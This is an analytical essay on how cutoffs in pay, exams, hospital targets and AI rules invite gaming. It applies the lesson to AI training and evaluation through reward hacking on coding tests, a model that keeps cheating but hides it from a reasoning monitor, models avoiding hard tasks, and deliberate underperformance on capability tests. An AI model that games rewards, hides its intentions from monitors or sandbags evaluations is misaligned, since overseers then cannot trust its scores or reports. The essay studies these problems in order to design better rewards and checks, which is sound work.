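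Linear pay removes bunching but does not stop gaming. Paying nursing homes a constant amount per minute of therapy would have removed the bunching at 720 minutes but still encouraged unnecessary therapy. In the cost-plus simulation for long-term hospitals, the spike also disappeared, but stays grew longer.

In *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018), Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer proposed keeping the agent uncertain about the weights. Suppose the nurse knows that one task will earn 0.8 per hour and the other 0.2, but not which. Ten hours on therapy earns either 8 or 2, while an even split earns 5 for certain. A nurse who dislikes risk will prefer the even split even if therapy is slightly easier. If she values money at its square root, ten hours on therapy is worth 2.12 to her on average and the even split is worth 2.24.

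The employer has to pay for this, because workers who bear more risk want higher wages. The method also works only if workers dislike risk. Someone who cares only about average earnings expects to earn 5 however they divide their hours, so even a slight preference for therapy leads them to spend all ten hours on it. An ordinary training algorithm also maximises only average reward, so randomly changing the weights on two parts of an AI model's reward would, on average, have the same effect as fixing them at their midpoint. A developer would have to build risk aversion into the reward, for example by using the square root of the weighted total.

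### Smoothing the jump or dividing it

Developers who see an AI model exploiting a cutoff in its reward might first try a ramp, where the reward rises gradually over a range of scores. In the earlier bonus example, a ramp stops agents from raising their scores only if each point adds less to the bonus than it costs. Each one-point range in that example holds 100 agents, a score of 10 earns 30, and raising a score costs 5 per point, so 600 agents climb to exactly 10. If the bonus instead rises evenly from 0 at a score of 7 to 30 at a score of 10, each point on the ramp is worth 10, and the same 600 agents climb to 10. If the ramp runs from 5 to 15, each point is worth only 3 and nobody moves.

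A short ramp is thus almost as bad as a jump. Behaviour changes when the reward for another point exceeds the effort of getting it. A hospital payer wants no hospital to change its behaviour to gain payment, but a developer wants the model to improve, so the reward for each extra point should outweigh the effort of real improvement but not the effort of faking it. If faking takes less effort, no slope will achieve both, and the developer has to make faking harder instead.

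Smoothing has the best evidence of any option here, including the two simulations and Pakistan's tax reform, in which bunching disappeared once kinks replaced notches. For an AI model, a smoother reward also gives a learning signal to attempts far below the pass mark. The drawback is that developers must reward partial success. A coding model that earns a twentieth of the reward for each of 20 tests can get 95 percent of it with a program that no user could run. Gaming then takes the form of pursuing easy points, like the boat that went back and forth over one arrow. If a reward model gives continuous scores, a model in training can also exploit small differences that mean nothing.

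Dividing the jump into smaller steps is a compromise. In the bonus example, 600 agents climb an average of 3 points each, or 1,800 points in total. If three bonuses of 10, at scores of 7, 10 and 13, replace the single bonus, each attracts only agents within 2 points, so 600 agents climb an average of 1 point each, or 600 points in total. Dividing a jump into n well-separated steps divides the total movement by n, as long as every point is equally hard to gain.

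With steps, as many agents move as before, and some move in places where nobody did previously, as happened with home therapy visits. If crossing takes almost no effort or risk, as with a false entry that nobody can detect, steps hardly help, because every agent crosses all of them. As with stepped reward models, steps work best where answers fall into separate levels of quality.

### Blurring or hiding the cutoff

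A developer could instead draw a new cutoff at random for each attempt. If the cutoff is equally likely to fall anywhere between 7 and 10, each score earns the same average reward as under the short ramp, so an optimizer that maximizes average reward will behave the same way. This helps only if the range is wide. It also slows training, because identical answers may receive different rewards and the algorithm needs more attempts to average out the randomness.

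Keeping a fixed cutoff secret prevents gaming only until the optimizer finds it. German midwives shifted few babies across the 875-gram line, perhaps because they did not remember it, which is some evidence that people game a cutoff less when they don't know where it is. But an optimizer that can choose its score and see whether it passed can locate a cutoff between 0 and 100 to within one point in seven tries, by halving the range each time.

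When a rule is secret, people also cannot challenge it, and honest workers do not know what standard to aim for. Secrecy may encourage overshooting too, since a hospital unsure which night brings the full payment might keep patients several nights longer to be safe.

### Adding a second measure

If a reward covers only part of the job, the multitask theory suggests measuring more of it. A coding model's reward could depend on hidden tests as well as visible ones, or on a reviewer's judgement of whether the code is readable. The benefit depends on the measures having different weaknesses. Suppose two checks each pass 10 percent of bad programs. If their mistakes are independent, only 1 percent of bad programs will pass both, but if the same trick gets bad programs past both checks, the figure is still 10 percent.

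If the developer rewards the sum of the two measures, the model can make up for a poor score on one by scoring higher on the easier one. Requiring a minimum score on each prevents this but creates two new cutoffs. Setting the reward equal to the lower score avoids both problems, but the model then learns nothing from improving its higher score.

When Medicare restricted which patients qualified for the long-term hospital price, hospitals became more selective about admissions. When it based payment on patients' conditions instead of therapy minutes, the recorded conditions changed. An AI model that can decline tasks or ask for clarification might similarly learn to take on the tasks where both measures are easy to satisfy. Developers would then see high scores on completed work, so they should also track which tasks the model avoids.

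### Checking the record

The last option is to leave the reward alone and check whether the result is genuine. A reviewer, human or automated, could read a sample of the model's programs to see whether they solve the problem or only recognise the tests. This makes faking harder to get away with without reducing the reward for real work, which neither a ramp nor a set of steps can do.

Rare checks deter cheating only if the penalty is large. Suppose the reviewer examines 5 percent of programs and catches 80 percent of the cheating among those, so cheating has a 4 percent chance of being caught. If cheating gains 1, and getting caught means losing that gain plus a further penalty, the penalty must be more than 24 for honesty to be the better choice on average. Few payers could impose that on a hospital. A developer can set a penalty of any size, but a very large one also does more harm to honest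 attempts that the reviewer mistakes for cheating.

When students in the birth-weight experiment faced audits and fines, they switched to lies the audit could not detect. Something similar can happen in AI training. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. The algorithm could not distinguish an honest attempt from a well-hidden cheat because it penalised neither.

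Developers can limit this by keeping some checks out of training. Training doesn't push the model to evade a check that never affects the reward, so that check gives a more reliable measure of how much cheating remains. The developer must therefore sometimes see the model cheat and leave that evidence out of the reward. The check still becomes less reliable if the developer keeps retraining until its results look good, because choosing which version to keep can favour models that evade it.

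## Pass marks and regulatory cutoffs: effects on the people and systems evaluated

A payer can make payments change gradually with a measured outcome, but a school has to decide whether a student graduates, and a company has to decide whether to release an AI model. These decisions are yes or no even when the score behind them is continuous, so a small change in the score matters a great deal to anyone near the cutoff. Teachers in New York responded to such a cutoff by changing marks, while emergency departments in England responded mainly by dealing with patients sooner.

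### How New York teachers raised failing scores

High school students in New York State take the Regents exams, which are scored from 0 to 100. By 2008, nearly all new students needed 65 on each of five core exams to graduate, while earlier students could get a lesser diploma with 55. For many years, teachers at the student's own school marked the papers. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, studied how these teachers inflated scores and what happened to students when reforms stopped it.

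Their main data cover 1.63 million exams taken in New York City between 2003 and 2010. As in the tax studies, they fitted a smooth curve to the scores away from the pass marks. They estimate that teachers raised about 44 percent of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just below a pass mark, or nearly 6 percent of all exams. Andrews (2016) reports that students taking the history exam were 14 times as likely to score 65 as 64.

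Students could hardly have caused the jump in scores at the pass mark, because only the graders had the charts that converted each exam's raw marks into a final score. In English, one more mark on an essay typically added four points, enough to turn a 63 into a 67. Scores on tests for younger pupils in the city, which the state graded centrally, had no such jump.

The official rules gave teachers an opportunity to raise scores by requiring schools to mark maths and science papers a second time if they scored between 60 and 64. Re-marking only the failing papers can correct a mistaken fail but leaves mistaken passes in place. If a borderline paper has a 40 percent chance of passing each time it is marked, a second marking after a fail raises its overall chance to 64 percent. Honest re-marking would have spread the new scores out, but almost all the surplus in maths and science was at exactly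 55 and 65.

Dee and colleagues found no evidence that teachers inflated exam scores because of bonuses or official school ratings. In a randomised experiment that tied bonuses to exam results, teachers raised 41 percent of borderline scores in the schools with bonuses and 44 percent in the others. Schools with poor official ratings inflated scores about as often as schools with good ones, and the practice was already common before those ratings existed. It persisted in departments that kept the same teachers but mostly did not continue in those where all the teachers had changed. Dee and colleagues suggest that teachers wanted to spare students the consequences of narrowly failing, which would mean that evaluators can inflate scores for people they know even when they have nothing to gain themselves.

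### What ended the practice

In February 2011, the *Wall Street Journal* published an analysis of the scores. That May, the state told schools to stop re-marking papers that fell just short. It later barred teachers from scoring their own students' exams, and in 2012 some city schools tried central grading a year before the rest. The table gives the share of borderline scores that graders raised to the pass mark of 65:

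| June exams | Schools in the 2012 trial | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, before the reforms | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011, re-marking banned | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012, trial schools graded centrally | 0.4% | 12.3% |

By June 2013 every school used central grading and the manipulation had disappeared. The 2012 comparison is strong evidence for central grading, because both groups faced the same exams, pass mark and publicity. It doesn't show that central grading would have worked without the earlier ban. The ban came soon after the bad press, so embarrassment may have contributed to the big fall in 2011.

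Inflating a student's score raised their chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points. But it reduced their chance of meeting the requirements for an advanced diploma by about 10 points, apparently because students who failed instead went back and learned the material. After the reforms, the share of borderline students who passed at the first attempt fell by 27 points. Within two years the gap had shrunk to 11 points, because about 60 percent of the extra failures had turned into passes.

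### England's four-hour target

Since 2004, English hospitals have had a target that emergency patients leave the department within four hours of arriving, whether they go home, to a ward or to another hospital. The government first required hospitals to meet this limit for 98 percent of patients, then lowered the requirement to 95 percent in late 2010. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in any week paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, more than twice the average payment for treating a patient. Managers could also lose their jobs if their hospital missed the target.

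Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, examined 24.7 million visits to 184 departments between 2011 and 2013. Departures spiked sharply just before the four-hour (240-minute) target. To estimate waits without the target, the researchers fitted a curve to the waits below 180 minutes and above 400. They found that the target shortened visits by an average of 21 minutes for patients in the 180-to-400-minute range, and by 59 minutes for those it moved from after four hours to before.

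Two findings make it less likely that staff produced the spike by writing down false times. Invented times tend to have too many of certain final digits, but less than 1 percent of the records looked wrong on that test. Nearly a quarter of hospitals also missed the target by less than two percentage points, which is odd if they could have altered a few more records.

Measuring the effect on deaths is harder. Patients who stay longer tend to be sicker, so moving some of them to before the cutoff raises the death rate there even if nobody's care changes. Gruber and colleagues first calculated the rate that this change in the mix would produce:

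expected death rate = ρ × rate for patients already leaving in time + (1 − ρ) × rate for patients moved

Here ρ is the share of patients leaving between three and four hours who would have done so without the target. Suppose that ρ is 0.8 and that, without the target, the death rate would be 2.7 percent for these patients and 3.7 percent for the rest. The expected rate for the whole group is then 2.9 percent. If the actual rate is 2.5 percent, the target has reduced the death rate by 0.4 percentage points, or about 14 percent.

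Those inputs are invented, but the result matches the study's estimate for deaths within 30 days. Gruber and colleagues kept the 14 percent figure in their 2023 published version. The Institute for Fiscal Studies estimated the benefit at around 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. Over a year, the reduction was only 3 percent, mostly because many more patients had died from any cause by then.

The target also distorted care. Doctors admitted 12 percent more of these patients to a ward, and the extra patients received little treatment there, so doctors seem to have admitted many of them just to meet the four-hour target. Total costs over 30 days rose by about 5 percent. New arrivals likely to need a long visit waited longer when more patients were close to the four-hour limit.

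The fall in deaths probably came from shorter waits rather than extra admissions. Waits and deaths fell most among patients with the most serious diagnoses, but admissions rose no more for them than for other patients. When the wards were full, doctors admitted fewer extra patients, but deaths fell by about the same amount.

The English result assumes that the patients whom staff hurried through to meet the four-hour target were otherwise like those who still waited longer. The two groups' ages and predicted risks of death were consistent with this, but the hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the estimated benefit too small. There are no systematic waiting times from before the target, so researchers cannot check the waiting-time curve against a period without it. According to Open Forum, similar rules in Australia reduced crowding, but their effect on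 30-day deaths remained unclear. The direction of the English result is therefore more certain than its size.

Bunching in New York and England had different causes. Teachers in New York could get a student over the pass mark by changing a score, while hospitals in England mostly had to get patients out sooner, which was good for many of them. A spike at a cutoff shows that people respond to it, but finding out what they did to cross it takes further investigation.

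The four-hour target gives staff no reason to hurry once a patient has waited more than four hours. This mattered less when few patients waited that long. England last met the 95 percent standard in 2013–14, according to the National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026). In 2025–26 hospitals met the target for 74.9 percent of patients overall and 60.9 percent in major departments. About 10 percent of patients waited 12 hours or more, up from 3 percent before the pandemic. The National Audit Office links the delays to full wards and slow discharges, so the target's design is probably not the main cause.

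### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Tests of AI models often score each answer as either 1 or 0, so every question has its own cutoff. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this scoring encourages hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. A model that admits it doesn't know gets 0, the same as for a wrong answer, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score.

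They propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each error and telling the model the value of t. A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so the model gains by answering only when its confidence exceeds t. If t is 0.75, each error costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

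Suppose a model knows 60 answers out of 100 and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others:

| Scoring | Score if it abstains on 40 | Expected score if it guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 60 | 70 |
| Minus 3 for each error | 60 | −20 |

The penalty also creates no notch, or sudden jump in expected score, at the confidence threshold t. When t is 75 percent, a model that is exactly 75 percent sure has an expected score of 0 whether it answers or not, and one that is 70 percent sure loses only 0.2 points on average by answering. Small misjudgements of confidence therefore lower the average score only slightly.

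Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong scoring, which rewards guessing over admitting ignorance. On the tenth, a model that admitted ignorance could still score below one that gave a fair answer containing errors. This incentive to guess follows mathematically from the scoring, but how much of the hallucination in actual models it causes is less certain, because the researchers didn't train models with and without the incentive and compare them.

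A pass mark on the whole test can also bring the guessing back. Suppose the model with 60 sure answers needs 65 points to pass. It fails if it abstains on everything else, but if it is 60 percent sure of each of five more answers and gives them all, it has about an 8 percent chance (0.6⁵) of passing. When failing by one point is no better than failing by 50, the penalty for errors does not deter a model that would otherwise fail. An evaluator who wants models to be honest about uncertainty should check the error rate as well as the total score.

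### Cutoffs in AI laws and company policies

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). Its developer has extra duties, such as assessing and reducing large-scale risks. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million.

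California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) and New York's RAISE Act (effective January 2027) use a compute cutoff ten times higher. Their main duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

In theory, few companies should keep their revenue just below the $500 million cutoff to avoid the duties. Suppose the duties cost $5 million a year and a company keeps 20 percent of each extra dollar of revenue as profit. It would need $25 million in extra revenue to cover that cost, so only companies with revenue between $500 million and $525 million would be better off staying below the cutoff. A company that doubles its revenue every year would usually skip that range.

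Bunching is more likely with compute, because developers plan it in advance and control it closely. A developer could stop a training run at 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations and try to make up the difference by improving its algorithms or letting the finished model work longer on each answer. The model would then comply with the rule but be about as capable, and perhaps as risky, as one above the cutoff.

Public evidence that developers keep training compute just below the EU threshold is lacking. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months, so it evidently isn't holding back most of the leading developers. A few could still be stopping short, but this would be hard to detect. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and if outside estimates are wrong by a factor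 of two, models clustered just below the threshold will appear on both sides of it.

Governments can also change the threshold. France and Germany pushed to raise it to ease the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary, but by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to doing so.

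AI companies also set cutoffs for themselves. In a safety framework, a developer describes levels of dangerous capability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, and promises safeguards if a model reaches one. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has levels called High and Critical. The levels are described in words, so the developer has to choose tests for each level and decide what result counts as reaching it.

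The number of attempts a company allows can determine whether a model reaches the cutoff. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 5 percent of attempts, and the company acts if the success rate reaches 50 percent. The model is far below the cutoff if it gets one attempt, but if it gets 20 and needs only one success, its rate rises to 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰). Either method might be defensible, but the company choosing between them also pays for the safeguards. New York's teachers had much less at stake when they marked their own students. A model could also underperform on purpose when a high score has consequences.

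### How to test for bunching

The standard tool is a density test that the economist Justin McCrary published in 2008. Counting the results on either side of a cutoff, as in the caliper test, can mislead when scores naturally become more common in one direction. McCrary's test allows for such a slope:

1. Sort the results into narrow bins, with no bin straddling the cutoff.
2. Fit a line to the bin heights on each side separately, giving the nearest bins the most weight.
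3. Extend both lines to the cutoff. Call the height just above it f₊ and the height just below it f₋.
4. Calculate θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋ and compare it with its standard error.

Without manipulation, θ should be close to zero. Its standard error is roughly √(4.8 × (1/N₊ + 1/N₋)), where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of results in the ranges used just above and just below the cutoff. German birth records for 2008 show 742 babies just below 1,500 grams and 65 just above. Using those counts as the two heights gives a θ of about −2.4 with a standard error of 0.28, which is much further from zero than chance would plausibly produce.

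Most evaluators would have less data. They need about 350 results close to the cutoff for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling there, and about 90 for the same chance of detecting a tenfold jump.

Few frontier models score near any given cutoff. If five did, chance alone would put all five on the same side one time in 16, so that result wouldn't meet the usual standard for statistical significance. Companies also use different tests, so their scores shouldn't be combined in one histogram.

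An evaluator can still apply the test where there are thousands of results, such as a human or AI grader's marks for individual answers. If 6 out of 10 is a pass and the grader gives far too many sixes, the grader is probably responding to the pass mark. The test can't show whether a company chose a convenient evaluation.

Scores can also spike at one value without manipulation. In one Regents science exam, 1,820 students scored 77, while 915 scored 76 and 917 scored 78, because two different raw marks converted to 77. Dee and colleagues had to correct for this. The same problem could easily arise in an AI test with 40 questions, which has only 41 possible totals. The density test will also miss manipulation that moves as many cases down across the cutoff as up.

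### Scoring and repeating the test

With a single model, an evaluator can learn more by testing it again than by looking for a spike in scores near the cutoff. Independent scoring has the best evidence behind it, which comes from New York's central grading of exams. For AI models, it requires outsiders with access to the model and enough staff. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

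Independent graders make mistakes too, and a developer who fails by a point will want to appeal. If only those who fail can appeal, the process repeats New York's one-sided re-marking. A fairer rule is to re-mark everyone within a few points of the pass mark, above or below, and use the average, although some who first passed will then fail.

Repeating a test reduces the effect of luck, provided the evaluator fixes the number of attempts beforehand and counts them all. If one pass is enough, a model with a 30 percent chance of passing each attempt has an 83 percent chance of passing in five independent attempts. Developers who can retest privately and publish the best result already have this advantage.

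Held-out tests, whose questions the developer has never seen, can expose a model that has learned the public test instead of the skill. If it scores 90 on the public questions and 70 on new ones of equal difficulty, the evaluator has good reason to investigate. But the developer can't check secret questions for errors, and a new set may accidentally be harder. Evaluators can reduce the second problem by first running each set on the same older models to compare difficulty. They can reduce the first by publishing questions after retiring them, though they then have to keep writing new ones.

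### Margins and secret cutoffs

A safety margin sets the cutoff on the cautious side of the level that matters. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a true score of 50 and test scores have a standard error of 3. If the developer adds safeguards whenever the measured score reaches 45, a model with a true score of 50 would go without them only about 5 percent of the time. A harmless model with a true score of 42 would get them unnecessarily 16 percent of the time. Averaging four independent tests would halve the standard error, so the margin could be half as wide with the same risk of missing a dangerous model.

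Margins work less well against gaming, because people will aim for the new cutoff. In the bonus example from the theory section, agents could profitably raise their scores by up to 6 points. A payer who wanted only agents with a natural score of 10 or more to get the bonus could set the cutoff at 16. This would exclude everyone with a natural score below 10, but an agent at 12 who refused to inflate their score would also lose a bonus they deserved.

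Keeping the cutoff secret makes it harder to aim for but creates serious legal problems. A company needs to know whether a rule will apply before it pays for a training run, and it would have strong grounds to object if it were fined for exceeding an unannounced cutoff. Kalai and colleagues raise a similar objection to unstated penalties on tests. Students could call the penalties unfair, and developers would struggle to agree on how cautious a model should be.

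Hiding the cutoff from graders has fewer drawbacks than hiding it from those being evaluated. New York gave graders the conversion chart, which they could use to bring a score to exactly 65, and withheld it from students, who couldn't have aimed that precisely. An evaluator could publish the pass mark, so that the developer loses no legal certainty, but have graders judge each answer without knowing which model wrote it, its running total or how marks convert into a verdict.

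The EU AI Act has a different safeguard against developers who stop just short of its threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. The Commission can decide to apply the Act's extra duties to a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it. A developer that uses 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations therefore can't count on escaping those duties. This makes the law less predictable for models near the threshold, though the Commission has to consider a published list of criteria, and developers far below the threshold still have a fairly good idea of where they stand.
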